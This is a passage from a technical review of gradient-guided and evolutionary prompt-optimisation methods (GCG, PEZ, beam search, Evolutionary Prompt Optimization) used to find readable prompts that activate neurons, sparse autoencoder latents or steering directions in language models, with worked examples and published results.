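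In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) tested how much the odd tokens in GCG's gibberish prompts matter. They had a model write 100 documents in response to an ordinary prompt, then used GCG to find another prompt that maximised the probability of those documents. The search found a jumble of word fragments around "of stars" for the prompt "Describe the star formation process." They measured how far each new prompt's output distribution was from the original's, using a divergence that is zero when the two are identical. The divergence was 4.4 for the jumble and 16.3 for GPT-4's readable guess at the original prompt.

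When Melamed and colleagues replaced single tokens with a placeholder, the outputs generally changed more for the jumbled prompts than for the original ones. This suggests that the effect of a jumbled prompt does not come only from a few recognisable words. If the same holds for prompts that activate a neuron, deleting the strange tokens to make a prompt readable could remove much of the activation, so a researcher should measure it again after every edit. Melamed and colleagues also got a better result for 90 per cent of the prompts when they started the search from GPT-4's guess instead of arbitrary tokens.

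### Optimising vectors and converting them to tokens

Another approach lets the input vary continuously during the search and converts it to tokens afterwards. In the Gumbel-softmax method, each position holds a weighted mixture of all the tokens. The search adjusts the weights by gradient, adds random noise, and gradually sharpens the mixture until one token has nearly all the weight. Thompson and colleagues report that this worked moderately well on small language models in 2018, but an attempt on the larger model BERT failed that same year.

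The simplest version drops the mixture, treats each embedding as a free vector and replaces each optimised vector with the nearest token at the end. In the small example, the best value at position 3 is 1.25 and the nearest token is B at 1, so the replacement lowers the contribution to the objective only from 3.125 to 3. With four tokens on a line, any point between them is close to one of them. But in the 5,120 dimensions of Pythia-12B's embeddings, 50,000 tokens leave nearly all of the space empty, and the token nearest to an optimised vector can be far away. Converting a whole prompt also changes every position at once, although the search optimised each vector to work with the others.

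Akar's thesis measures this loss for an objective defined on a model's internal activations. A steering vector is a direction that changes a model's behaviour when added to the residual stream, and the one in the thesis made models answer English questions in German. Akar searched for 20 tokens that would have the same effect when appended to a question. The search minimised the squared distance between the residual stream with those tokens and the one with the steering vector, summed over four layers and a fixed set of positions.

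With free vectors instead of tokens, and the steering vector at its original strength, Gemma 2 2B answered 97 per cent of 30 questions in German. With tokens found by GCG, it answered 53 per cent in German. For Qwen3-1.7B, the figures were 93 and 80 per cent. The size of the gap is uncertain, because one GCG run on Gemma with more precise arithmetic reached 70 per cent. When Akar replaced each optimised vector with the nearest token, the model gave no German answers.

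PEZ, a method by Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, converts to tokens at every step instead of only at the end. It keeps a continuous vector for each position and repeats three operations:

1. Find the nearest token to each vector.
2. Compute the gradient with those tokens as the prompt.
3. Use that gradient to move the continuous vectors, not the tokens.

The third operation distinguishes PEZ from earlier methods, which move the prompt back to the nearest tokens after each update and can undo the update entirely. At position 3 of the small example, with a step of 0.05 times the slope, the first step moves the vector from 0 to 0.25. The nearest token is still A, so the earlier methods return the vector to 0, and every later step repeats this. PEZ keeps the 0.25 and continues to 0.5 and then 0.75, where B is the nearest token. The vector eventually moves back and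 forth around 1.5, the boundary between B and C, and spends most of its steps nearest to B, the better of the two.

Wen and colleagues used PEZ to find eight-token descriptions of images. PEZ scored slightly higher than two methods that round after each update. On one dataset, it scored 0.697 for similarity to the original image, against 0.689 and 0.688. It also worked with a far wider range of step sizes. Running it from five starting points and keeping the best result raised the score to 0.705, a gain about as large as its lead over the other two methods. These results concern image similarity, and the objective for a neuron may be harder to optimise. PEZ follows gradients at real prompts, but it never compares a set of candidates by their exact scores, so an error like the one at D can send it in the wrong direction for many steps.

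### How good is the estimate for real latents?

Cardoso and colleagues tested the token gradient on 50 sparse autoencoder latents from different layers of Gemma 2 2B. They had already run GCG on six prompts for each latent and stored every intermediate prompt. For each stored prompt from the most and least successful of the six runs, they generated 128 new candidates. GCG's usual procedure produced 64 of these, with a shortlist of 1,024 tokens per position. For the other 64, they ignored the gradient and sampled replacements from the model's predictions for the position being changed. They then checked where the token gradient ranked each replacement that increased the activation.

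GCG's candidate tokens were almost equally likely to improve the prompt whatever their rank on the shortlist. However, the few very large improvements tend to come from the highest-ranked tokens, which accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain.

The shortlist can still be useful despite the even spread. Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so all 1,024 tokens on a shortlist come from the top 0.4 per cent. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens uniformly from the whole vocabulary, improvements were more common at the better ranks. The gradient thus seems to separate promising regions of the vocabulary from poor ones, without ordering the best tokens accurately. GCG draws uniformly from its shortlist. Drawing the highest-ranked tokens more often might find more of the large gains, but would try fewer different tokens.

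The candidates from the model's own predictions also revealed a systematic error in the gradient's ranking. Many of those that improved the prompt were at the top of the ranking, but a second cluster, mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, was at the very bottom. A search that uses only gradient shortlists would hardly ever try these tokens. Model predictions supply many of them with little extra computation, because a forward pass produces the probabilities anyway, and they also favour tokens that fit the preceding text.

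Even a weak filter can be worth using because the gradient takes little computation. With 32 candidates per step, it takes about as much as testing three more candidates. An unguided search could test 35 random candidates with the same computation, so the shortlist only has to make the average candidate about a tenth more useful to be worthwhile. However, Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) found in *May I have your Attention?* that guided and unguided search had nearly the same average loss on another kind of objective. A search for high activations therefore needs its own unguided control with the same number of model runs.

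Most comparisons in Akar's thesis keep the search fixed and change the objective, which can greatly affect the results. When GCG maximised the probability that Gemma 2 2B would begin its answer with a particular German sentence, 37 per cent of the answers were in German. The share rose to 87 per cent when GCG instead matched the activations produced by the steering vector at twice its original strength. For Qwen3-1.7B, the same change raised the share from 83 to 97 per cent. Akar tried only one German sentence, so a better one might narrow the gap.

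In one experiment that did change the search, Akar looked for a single string of tokens that would work for 20 questions at once, and in some runs had another language model, GPT-5.5, rewrite the string as readable text halfway through. Gemma 2 2B answered 97 per cent of 30 new questions in German when the search included the rewrite, and 73 per cent when it didn't. The final distance from the target activations was not noticeably smaller, so the rewrite seems to have led the search to a string that worked for more questions without improving the objective. A rewrite might therefore help a lot in finding a readable prompt that reliably activates a latent, but might not help at all in finding the highest activation. The samples are small, and most of the thesis's runs used a single random seed.

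### From one prompt to a beam of fifty

A search that keeps only one prompt has only one place to continue from. *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues, 2026) combines GCG's shortlist with a beam of 50 texts. The search changes an English text to lower a network's prediction of how well machines will translate it, with an added term in the objective for grammaticality. The same search would work for a neuron's activation, which is also a differentiable number that depends on the tokens.

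The beam starts from a real text instead of random tokens. Each iteration then has the following steps:

1. Compute the token gradient for every text in the beam.
2. Shortlist the 200 combinations of position and token with the strongest gradients, leaving out punctuation and any position that changed in the last two iterations.
3. Make 64 candidates from each text, choosing positions with large gradients more often and drawing the new token uniformly from that position's shortlist.
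4. Score all the candidates exactly, about 3,200 in total.
5. Fill 35 places in the next beam with the best candidates and 15 with candidates picked at random from the rest.

Starting from real text makes fluency easier to maintain, because the search only has to keep a sentence grammatical rather than create one from random tokens. In one version of their method, Kalikman and colleagues also restrict swaps to whole English words, of which about 10,000 are single tokens. Another version allows word fragments at first, then runs a second search to lower the perplexity. It turned "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today." into "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today.", which the network predicted to be harder to translate. For interpretability, the search would start from a dataset example that already activates the latent, which also avoids the problem of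 a zero gradient. However, the search may then stay close to what the dataset already contains.

When the search chooses positions by gradient, it can keep replacing the token at one position whose gradient is much larger than the others, possibly alternating between two choices. Freezing recently chosen positions for two iterations makes the search try other positions first. By the time a position is unfrozen, changes to the surrounding tokens may have altered which token is best there.

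The 15 random places let some lower-scoring texts survive. This could give the search time to complete a word that the tokenizer splits in two, but the chance is small. A particular candidate outside the best 35 has about a 0.5 per cent chance of getting a random place, and one of its 64 offspring must then contain the missing half. The random places are more useful for keeping the beam varied. The objective used by Kalikman and colleagues limits that variety by penalising texts that move too far from the beam's average.

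The two-stage version lowered the average translation quality score from 0.93 for the original texts to 0.82. Paraphrases by a language model scored 0.88, and texts that a language model wrote without any search scored 0.86. Human readers found the searched texts somewhat less natural. Neither the paraphrases nor the unsearched texts came from a gradient-guided search on a single text, so these figures show that the whole method works but not how much the beam contributes. One beam iteration scores as many candidates as 100 steps of GCG with 32 candidates each, so a fair test would give a single-text search 100 such steps per beam iteration.

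## Evolutionary Prompt Optimization on Pythia-12B

Thompson and colleagues designed Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO) to find readable prompts that strongly activate a neuron. The two aims conflict, and the right compromise depends on the neuron and on what the user wants to know. EPO therefore uses its population to search under several fluency penalties at once, and the user picks from the results. By contrast, all 50 texts in the beam that Kalikman and colleagues used competed on the same objective.

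### The algorithm

For a prompt $\mathbf{t}$ with activation $f(\mathbf{t})$ and mean cross-entropy $C(\mathbf{t})$, the objective is

$$L_\lambda(\mathbf{t}) = f(\mathbf{t}) - \lambda\, C(\mathbf{t}).$$

The fluency penalty λ works like a rate of exchange. At λ = 10, a prompt with one more unit of cross-entropy needs 10 more units of activation to get the same score, while at λ = 0.1 it needs only a tenth of a unit. EPO keeps $M$ prompts in $M$ slots, and each slot has its own λ:

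```
1  population = M random prompts of n tokens; slot i has penalty λ_i
2  gradients  = token gradient of the objective for every prompt
3  shortlists = for each position, the k tokens with the highest gradient
4  candidates = r copies of every prompt, each with one random shortlisted swap
5  slot i     = the candidate with the highest L at λ_i, out of all M × r
6  every 30 iterations, keep one prompt and delete the rest (collapse restart)
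7  return to line 2 until T iterations are done
```

For Pythia-12B, Thompson and colleagues used 8 slots, 12-token prompts, shortlists of 512 tokens, 32 candidates per prompt and 300 iterations. The eight values of λ ranged from 0.1 to 10, each about 1.93 times the one before.

EPO has no crossover. The slots affect each other only through line 5, where a child of the prompt in one slot can be selected for any other slot. Selection is "with replacement", so one candidate may fill several slots. With one slot and λ = 0, the algorithm is GCG. Like GCG, EPO selects only among the children, so it has to store its best prompts separately.

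The gradient in line 2 covers the whole objective, including the fluency term. Thompson and colleagues think a separate calculation for fluency would probably be more reliable, but they wanted to avoid the extra parameter it would need. The model that measures fluency can differ from the one that contains the neuron, provided both use the same tokens. Thompson and colleagues found that larger models gave prompts that people understood more easily. The experiments used Pythia-12B for both purposes, so one run gave both the activation and the cross-entropy.

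### Selection by hand

The table shows the effect of λ on the scores of the seven prompts that Thompson and colleagues published for neuron 5 in layer 27. The cross-entropy is the natural logarithm of the published perplexity. The last four columns give $L_\lambda$ for four values of λ, with the best value in each column in bold.

| | Prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
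|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wont get it. I think Jace is the best. | −0.11 | 3.21 | −0.43 | −1.72 | −3.32 | −32.22 |
| 2 | wont get it. I think Jace is the best m | 2.27 | 3.37 | 1.93 | 0.59 | −1.10 | **−31.38** |
| 3 | wont win it. I think Jace is the best m | 2.66 | 3.64 | 2.30 | 0.84 | **−0.98** | −33.75 |
| 4 | wont get it. I think Jace is the surprise m | 3.02 | 4.13 | 2.61 | 0.96 | −1.11 | −38.23 |
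| 5 | wont get taken. I think Jace is the surprise m | 3.30 | 4.61 | 2.84 | **0.99** | −1.31 | −42.83 |
| 6 | naive poker is. ALL predict JLO being the first m | 4.52 | 7.09 | 3.81 | 0.97 | −2.57 | −66.42 |
| 7 | selection poker is. ALL predict JLO being the first m | 4.59 | 7.35 | **3.85** | 0.91 | −2.76 | −68.93 |

At λ = 0.1 cross-entropy hardly matters, and the most activating prompt scores highest although it is gibberish. At λ = 10 prompt 2 scores highest, although it isn't the most fluent. Replacing the full stop of prompt 1 with "m" raises the activation by 2.38 and the cross-entropy by only 0.15, so the swap raises the score even at that penalty.

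Two prompts tie when λ equals the difference in their activations divided by the difference in their cross-entropies. For prompts 2 and 3 this is 0.39 / 0.276, or about 1.42. Repeating this division for each neighbouring pair shows that prompt 7 wins up to λ = 0.27, prompt 6 up to 0.49, prompt 5 up to 0.57, prompt 4 up to 0.74, prompt 3 up to 1.42 and prompt 2 up to about 15.

If these seven prompts were the only candidates, only five would appear in EPO's eight slots. Prompt 2 would fill the three slots with the highest penalties, prompt 7 would fill the two with the lowest, and prompts 3, 4 and 6 would fill one each. Prompt 5 would be absent because it wins only when λ is between 0.49 and 0.57, and none of the eight λ values falls in that interval. Prompt 1 would also be absent because it wins only when λ is above 15, which is outside the range.

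Under selection without replacement, a slot would get a worse prompt if its best one had already been used for another slot. Thompson and colleagues report in a footnote that this version performed substantially worse, but give no figures. A more varied population is therefore not automatically better, at least when the variety comes from filling slots with their second- or third-best prompts.

The tie values also show why the range of λ must suit the neuron. If every activation in the table were ten times as large, every tie value would be too, and six of the eight slots would each hold one of the two gibberish "poker" prompts. Thompson and colleagues warn that their settings assume an objective on about the same scale as the cross-entropy, and that other objectives need rescaling or different settings.

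### Prompts that no penalty selects

Thompson and colleagues describe EPO's output as a Pareto frontier, the set of prompts that no other prompt found by the search beats on both activation and fluency. A search that scores prompts by a weighted sum can reach only part of that frontier.

A hypothetical eighth prompt with an activation of 3.6 and a cross-entropy of 5.5 (a perplexity of about 245) would be more activating than prompt 5 and more fluent than prompt 6, so it would belong on the frontier. It would also be useful to readers, because the published list has nothing between perplexities of 101 and 1,204. But at λ = 0.5 it would score 0.85, below prompt 5's 0.99, and at every other λ at least one published prompt would also score higher.

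If we plot cross-entropy on the horizontal axis and activation on the vertical axis, points with the same score lie on a straight line with slope λ. The winner is the last point that the line touches as it moves upwards. The line can touch only the convex part of the frontier, where a string pulled tight over the top of the points would touch them. Between prompts 5 and 6, the string passes through an activation of 3.74 at a cross-entropy of 5.5. The eighth prompt lies below the string, so no choice of λ selects it, and adding more slots would not help.

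The published results are consistent with this. In all nine lists, for six neurons and three target tokens, each further unit of cross-entropy brings less activation than the one before, within rounding error. All the listed prompts therefore lie on the convex part of the frontier. The searches may also have scored useful prompts below it, but the lists don't contain them. A different rule could keep such prompts, for example by capping cross-entropy for each slot and choosing the most activating prompt within that cap. With a cap of 6, the eighth prompt would beat prompt 5.

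### The collapse restart

At a collapse restart, EPO draws a new penalty $\lambda_r$ uniformly at random between 0.667 and 6 and keeps only the prompt with the highest score under that penalty. Thompson and colleagues observed the usual improvement within about 10 iterations at every level of fluency.

The range of $\lambda_r$ strongly favours fluent prompts. For neuron 5 in layer 27, prompt 2 would survive about 86 per cent of restarts, prompt 3 about 13 per cent and prompt 4 about 1 per cent. The two "poker" prompts have the highest activations but would never survive, because they win only when λ is below 0.49. The restart discards the gibberish, and the low-penalty slots search again from a readable prompt. This could help if the search could no longer improve the gibberish, but it could also lose a rare combination of tokens that the search won't find again.

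After a restart, the search can still move far from the survivor. Each iteration changes one token, so 30 iterations are enough to replace all 12 tokens more than twice. The new prompts will usually resemble the survivor, though, because selection keeps what already works.

The different penalties might also help the search reach words that the tokenizer splits in two. Suppose the first half of such a word is 1,000 times less likely in its place than the token it replaces. The mean cross-entropy of a 12-token prompt then rises by $\ln(1000)/12$, or about 0.58, even if later tokens remain equally likely. In the slot with λ = 10, this lowers the score by 5.8 points, which the activation is unlikely to make up. In the slot with λ = 0.1, it lowers the score by only 0.06. A half-word that raises the activation a little could therefore survive there until another swap completes the word, and the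 finished prompt could then take over a slot with a higher penalty. But if half the word adds no activation, other candidates will displace it even at λ = 0.1. Thompson and colleagues suggest that inserting and deleting tokens might work better.

### The budget

Eight prompts with 32 children each give 256 candidates per iteration, or 76,800 over 300 iterations. A restart may leave only one prompt to produce children in the next iteration, and nine such iterations would reduce the total by about 2,000. The search also computes a token gradient for each prompt, up to 2,400 in all. If each gradient takes as long as three forward passes, the gradients add about 9 per cent to the computation. Running the model on every candidate takes most of the 200 seconds that a search needs on one GPU.

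With the same total number of candidates and 32 per iteration, GCG could run one search for 2,400 iterations or eight independent searches for 300 iterations each. A user who wants only the most activating prompt might prefer either option, because EPO uses several of its slots for fluent prompts.

### Making the model predict a chosen word

Thompson and colleagues first tested EPO on the model's output. Before a model computes probabilities for the next token, it gives every token a score, called a logit. For a target token $g$, the objective was

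$$m(\mathbf{t})_g - \max_{i \neq g} m(\mathbf{t})_i,$$

where $m(\mathbf{t})_i$ is the logit of token $i$. A positive value means that the target is the most likely next token. They rejected any prompt that contained the target's letters, in capitals or lower case, because the search otherwise often just repeated the target.

EPO ran twice for each target, and the published results cover "dog", "AI" and "grand". For "dog", the prompt "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a" had a difference of −1.58. Changing the last word to "your" raised it to 0.97, which makes "dog" about 2.6 times as likely as the next best token, at a perplexity of only 91. For "grand", the search found "Retail Center, Tradewinds Kona, speaks during its", with a difference of 3.48 and a perplexity of 115. "Grand" is a reasonable prediction here because the phrase could naturally continue as "its grand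 opening". The highest-scoring prompts, regardless of fluency, reached differences between 4.5 and 4.9, but their perplexities ranged from about 1,500 to 19,000.

These results show that the search can find readable prompts when it has a clear target. However, getting the model to predict a common word is probably easier than activating an arbitrary neuron, because ordinary text contains many contexts that lead to that word, while a neuron may not have a readable trigger.

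### Six neurons, one run each

To get an unbiased impression, Thompson and colleagues ran EPO once on each of six neurons in different layers. The highest activations were as follows:

| Neuron | Perplexity below 100 | Any perplexity | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2, neuron 0 | 2.59 | 6.71 | 39% |
| Layer 7, neuron 1 | 0.22 | 3.41 | 6% |
| Layer 12, neuron 2 | 4.95 | 6.78 | 73% |
| Layer 17, neuron 3 | 3.03 | 3.62 | 84% |
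| Layer 22, neuron 4 | 2.60 | 5.41 | 48% |
| Layer 27, neuron 5 | 3.02 | 4.59 | 66% |

Requiring fluent prompts reduced the target quantity by widely varying amounts, which supports the decision not to fix a single λ in advance. However, the figure for layer 7 depends heavily on the perplexity cut-off. A prompt with a perplexity of 112 reached 1.98, or 58 per cent of the maximum.

A prompt can also have low perplexity without making sense. The best prompt under the limit for layer 22 was "BURG Code and SA 2000-01:9, a", with a perplexity of 86. The Pile contains code, references and lists as well as prose, so a fragment like this can be statistically ordinary and still be little help in understanding the neuron.

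Thompson and colleagues tested which tokens mattered in three of the prompts. At each position, they used the token gradient to choose 32 replacements and measured the activation with each one. If the worst replacement removes nearly all the activation, the neuron depends on that position. If even the best replacement lowers the activation a lot, the neuron depends on that particular token. The neuron in layer 2 depended mostly on tokens near the end of the prompt, while those in layers 12 and 17 also responded to earlier words. The test takes only 384 runs of the model for a 12-token prompt, so it adds little computation to a search.

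### Sixty runs on one neuron

Thompson and colleagues' most detailed experiment consisted of 60 runs on the "for example" neuron (layer 10, neuron 5). The highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2 across all prompts, and from 0 to 8.6 across prompts with a cross-entropy below 5. Some runs therefore found no fluent prompt that activated the neuron.

A single run that reached 2.4 would not reveal the neuron's preference for phrases about examples, which is clear only at activations above about 5. The results for the six other neurons each come from a single run, so the low fluent activation in layer 7 may be due to an unlucky start rather than the lack of a readable trigger.

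In a single run, much of the improvement in the later iterations was at low cross-entropy, which means that the search was mostly making its prompts more fluent. A researcher interested only in the highest activation might therefore do better with shorter runs from more starting prompts. The best balance between the length and number of runs depends on how likely each run is to succeed, and 60 runs on one neuron aren't enough to estimate that for other neurons.

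The runs found many forms of the same idea, including "so for example", "eg", the Spanish word "ejemplo" and the misspelling "exampl", as well as combinations such as "(ie example, if" and "example f.ie.". Thompson and colleagues think the combinations suggest that the neuron responds to several phrases and adds up the evidence. They think "example f.ie." most likely exploits a mechanism that responds to both "example" and "i.e.".

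The published prompts are only weak evidence for this explanation, because the surrounding words differ too. The prompt that ends in "example f.ie." has an activation of 7.43. Two prompts that end in the ordinary phrase "so for example" have activations of 7.34 and 10.13. The words before that phrase account for the difference of 2.79 between them, while the "example f.ie." prompt exceeds the weaker one by only 0.09. The highest activation, 10.16, comes from a prompt that ends in "example,". A proper test would compare "example", "i.e." and the combination while keeping the rest of the prompt fixed.

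To compare the search with ordinary scanning, Thompson and colleagues took the 64 most activating examples from 500 million tokens of the Pile. At a cross-entropy of about 4, the search's prompts had activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than those in the corpus. At higher cross-entropies, their activations were well above any in the corpus.

At 200 seconds each, the 60 runs would take about 3 hours and 20 minutes and score 4.6 million prompts, or about 55 million tokens. That is roughly a ninth of the tokens in the scan, although the same scan could have covered every other neuron too. Because individual runs vary so much, the comparison is better evidence of what 60 pooled searches would achieve than of what a single search would.

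Prompts that activate a neuron more strongly don't always make it easier to understand. For neuron 1000 in layer 3, the top dataset example had an activation of 4.6, and EPO found prompts with higher activations. These prompts included the word "depending", list labels such as "1:", and words for components such as "modules" and "subsystem". The neuron was polysemantic, and Thompson and colleagues could not identify a single pattern even among the strongest prompts.

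### Random directions in the residual stream

The broadest experiment used directions in the residual stream instead of neurons. Thompson and colleagues chose 50 random vectors at each of seven layers, 350 in all. For a vector $v$ and a residual stream $\mathbf{x}_L$ at layer $L$, the search maximised

$$\left(\frac{\mathbf{x}_L(\mathbf{t}) - \mu_L}{\sigma_L}\right) \cdot v,$$

where $\mu_L$ and $\sigma_L$ are the mean and standard deviation used to normalise the stream. A high value means that the prompt pushes the model's internal state strongly in the direction of $v$.

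They compared EPO with two simpler methods, sampling 1,024 prompts of random tokens and scanning 100 million tokens of the Pile. Some directions are much easier to match than others, so they measured each result in standard deviations above the random prompts' mean for that direction.

EPO achieved the highest alignments when prompts didn't have to be fluent. Among EPO prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, alignments were slightly lower than for the dataset examples, although the two distributions were broadly similar. Fluent EPO prompts therefore had no advantage over examples from a large dataset scan here, unlike for the "for example" neuron.

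The comparison slightly favours the scan, because Thompson and colleagues applied the limit of 6 only to EPO's prompts. They didn't filter the dataset examples because these were known to be real text. But 5.9 is only two standard deviations above the average for 12-token slices of the Pile, so a small share of real text would fail the same test. The examples that best match a random direction may well be unusual text.

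EPO was far better than random sampling. The best of 1,024 draws from a normal distribution is typically a little over 3 standard deviations above the mean. Thompson and colleagues use 7.5 standard deviations as a benchmark for EPO and say that reaching it would take about a trillion random draws, though a normal distribution implies about 30 trillion. Random sampling is impractical at either figure, but that doesn't show that EPO's particular design is good, since even a simple search that keeps improvements would do much better than random draws.

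EPO could influence every layer tested, though alignments were substantially lower in the middle layers. Users could also trade alignment for fluency. Accepting prompts up to 3 standard deviations below the best alignment gave cross-entropies very similar to those of text from the Pile.

### What the population adds

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the population. Thompson and colleagues expect the different penalties and the restarts to help EPO avoid local optima, but they report no runs with a different number of slots or without restarts. They leave a detailed study of these choices, and comparisons with other algorithms, to later work.

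One could test the shared population directly by running eight independent searches, each with one of the eight penalties and 32 candidates per iteration. Together they would score as many prompts as EPO, but no child could move to another slot. A second test would keep EPO's shared selection and remove only the restarts. Both tests would need many random starts, because a difference of several units between two single runs on the "for example" neuron could easily be chance.

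The published lists suggest that the eight slots may not explore eight different possibilities. Of the 12 prompts for the neuron in layer 17, eight are variations on "hit on TV, streaming online", with a different word at the start or a different adjective. Three others are nearly identical to one another. Cardoso and colleagues later blamed EPO's weak results in their benchmark on this rapid convergence, and Graham and colleagues found that EPO often got stuck even with restarts. Near-duplicates show how much activation is lost for a small gain in fluency, but they reveal little about other kinds of text that might activate the neuron.

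The size of the shortlist may matter as much as the population. Thompson and colleagues did no systematic tuning, but in their rough experience a smaller $k$ made the search converge faster and produced much less fluent prompts. With $k = 32$, a 12-token prompt has only 384 shortlisted swaps, and the 32 children in each iteration cover about 8 per cent of them, against 0.5 per cent with $k = 512$. The search therefore finds the swaps with the highest estimates quickly, but the small shortlist excludes many tokens that might fit the surrounding text better. Thompson and colleagues suggest starting with a small $k$ and increasing it later, when further improvement requires more options. They didn't test such a schedule, and the settings they used for every experiment favour exploration over speed.

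## Sparse autoencoder latents and richer mutations

Thompson and colleagues gave Evolutionary Prompt Optimization only one mutation, the single-token swap. Later researchers applied the algorithm to sparse autoencoder latents and gave it more ways to change a prompt. Some of these mutations draw tokens from a language model's predictions, and others replace many tokens at once.

### Drawing tokens from the model's predictions

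In 2024, a group of interpretability researchers tried EPO on latents from two small open models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 1 2B. They started with the published code and a GPT-2 latent that seems to respond to text about legalising or decriminalising something. Their first attempt produced a mostly readable prompt that activated the latent more strongly than any dataset example. This was a weak comparison, because the dataset examples came from about 3 million tokens, whereas Thompson and colleagues scanned 500 million for their "for example" neuron.

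For Gemma, the group wrote its own version of EPO with 8 slots, fluency penalties from 1 to 20, and prompts of 20 tokens. It made 128 candidates per slot in each of 750 iterations. That comes to 768,000 candidates, ten times as many as in a run on Pythia-12B, and a search took about five minutes. Each candidate was a copy of a current prompt with these changes:

1. Pick one position at random, then pick each other position with a probability of 1.5 divided by the prompt length.
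2. At every chosen position, draw a new token according to the model's predictions from the preceding text. Four times out of five, allow only tokens on the gradient's shortlist.
3. One time in ten, also swap a random token into another position.

These draws favour tokens that fit the preceding text, so they produce fewer gibberish candidates than uniform draws from the shortlist. The strength of this preference depends on a "temperature" chosen at random between 0 and 2. At temperature $T$, the search raises each probability to the power $1/T$ before drawing. If one token is 100 times as probable as another, the search draws it 10,000 times as often at a temperature of 0.5 but only 10 times as often at 2. Because the temperature varies, some candidates stay close to ordinary text while others are more unusual.

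Draws that ignore the shortlist can reach tokens that the gradient underrates, such as the punctuation Cardoso and colleagues found at the bottom of its ranking. Changing several positions together allows larger jumps. When the sequence has 20 tokens, about three quarters of candidates have at least two chosen positions. But a helpful replacement often comes with a harmful one, and selection can only keep or reject them together.

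The results mostly matched what the top dataset examples suggested. The search also corrected one label, since the group had thought that one latent responded to prohibitions, but the prompts the search found for it were mainly about meetings. For a latent that responds to the word "quite", the most activating prompts simply repeated "quite", so the group published more readable prompts that activated it less. A prompt for a latent that responds to repeated tokens contained the fragment "shenan", which didn't repeat anything. The group suspected that the search had picked a token that the latent makes the model more likely to predict, rather than one that normally activates the latent.

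This evidence is qualitative. The group hand-picked most of the latents it discussed, although it also published prompts for 400 random ones. It didn't test a competing method or count successes. On Gemma, it measured how far the residual stream pointed in the latent's direction, leaving out the autoencoder's bias and scaling, so one can't calculate activation ratios from these scores. The experiments show that EPO can find readable prompts for latents, but they don't show which of the added mutations helped.

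They also exposed a weakness of cross-entropy. At the start of a text, Gemma gave unusually high probabilities to word fragments such as "increa" and "maneu", so the fluency penalty favoured them and many prompts began with one. The group solved this by putting the standard opening of a chat message before every prompt, which changed the model's predictions for the first token.

### Maximising two latents at once

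The same group looked for prompts that activate both the legalisation latent and a latent for the superhero Wonder Woman in GPT-2 on the same token. They first spent a few minutes trying to write one by hand. Their sentence about Wonder Woman campaigning for cannabis ended in "Wonder-weed", but the Wonder Woman latent was active on "Wonder-" and the legalisation latent on "weed".

A search needs a single number to maximise, so it has to combine the two activations $a$ and $b$. The group tried the sum, the minimum and the maximum before settling on

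$$\left(\mathrm{ReLU}(a+c)^{0.1} + \mathrm{ReLU}(b+c)^{0.1}\right)^{10},$$

known as an $L_{0.1}$ norm. The constant $c$ is an offset that lets a slightly negative activation still have a slope. With $c = 0$, the four combinations give the following scores:

| $a$ | $b$ | Sum | Minimum | Maximum | $L_{0.1}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5,120 |
| 9 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 3,263 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

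Under the sum, a search can reach a high score by activating only one latent, and the maximum encourages this even more. The minimum rewards balance, but its gradient depends only on the weaker latent, so it gives no information about how a swap would affect the stronger one. The $L_{0.1}$ norm also rewards balance, and its gradient covers both latents. At activations of 9 and 1, a small increase in the weaker latent raises the norm about seven times as much as the same increase in the stronger one.

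The group couldn't get both latents active with a reasonable fluency penalty, probably because natural sentences rarely bring two unrelated subjects together in one word. It therefore made the penalty very small. Both activations were then high, but lower than a search for each latent alone could reach. Combining the activations with this norm also changes the scale of the objective. Two activations of 5 give a score of 5,120, while a penalty of λ = 10 on a cross-entropy of 5 subtracts only 50. Anyone using the norm with a fluency penalty would have to rescale one of them.

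Cardoso and colleagues used the same norm on pairs of latents in Gemma 2 2B. Some pairs were impossible to maximise together, because the latents respond to different words and a single token can't be both. The search worked better when at least one latent responds to the subject of a longer passage. For a latent about Marvel superhero films and another about magnets, it produced a prompt containing "Stark magnet", which fits both subjects because Tony Stark is a Marvel character. Cardoso and colleagues call the experiment brief, and show three successful pairs without giving the activations or the number of failures.

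### How a coordinated change leaves a local optimum

*ContextBench*, the benchmark by Graham and colleagues, allows a more systematic test of richer mutations. Its two new operators let another language model replace many tokens of a prompt at once. An imaginary latent that responds to famous people, and most strongly to those from the past, shows why this might help:

| Name in the prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy | Score at λ = 1 |
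|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor Swift | 6 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Isaac Swift | 3 | 4.6 | −1.6 |
| Taylor Newton | 4 | 4.6 | −0.6 |
| Isaac Newton | 9 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

With single-token swaps, the search can get from "Taylor Swift" to "Isaac Newton" only through "Isaac Swift" or "Taylor Newton", which both score lower than "Taylor Swift". Replacing both names at once avoids this intermediate step.

The right pair is hard to find. If the search draws each token uniformly from a shortlist of 512, the chance of drawing this pair is 1 in 262,144, even when it has already chosen the right two positions. Suppose a language model gives "Isaac" a probability of 1 in 100, and "Newton" a probability of 1 in 2 after "Isaac" but 1 in 10,000 after "Taylor". Drawing the first name, then drawing the surname with the new first name in place, produces "Isaac Newton" once in 200 attempts on average. Drawing both from the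 predictions for the old prompt produces it once in a million, because the surname's probability is still the one after "Taylor".

Changing several tokens at once is therefore much more useful when each new token depends on the others. Replacing them independently, even with plausible tokens, changes the sequence more but seldom produces a matching pair.

### Rewriting and refilling prompts

EPO-Assist, one of the two operators, uses GPT-4o to rewrite the population:

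1. Every 50 iterations, list the current prompts for GPT-4o in order of activation.
2. Ask it to look for common patterns and write new prompts of about the same length in natural language. Some should be grammatical paraphrases of the best prompts, at least one should closely resemble the top prompt, and others should test different guesses about what activates the latent.
3. Add the new prompts to the population and continue with gradient-guided swaps.

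GPT-4o can only generalise from what the search has already found, because it doesn't receive a description of the latent or any dataset examples. If several broken prompts mention scientists, for instance, it can write a proper sentence about another scientist. But its proposals are unlikely to help if the whole population is in a poor region.

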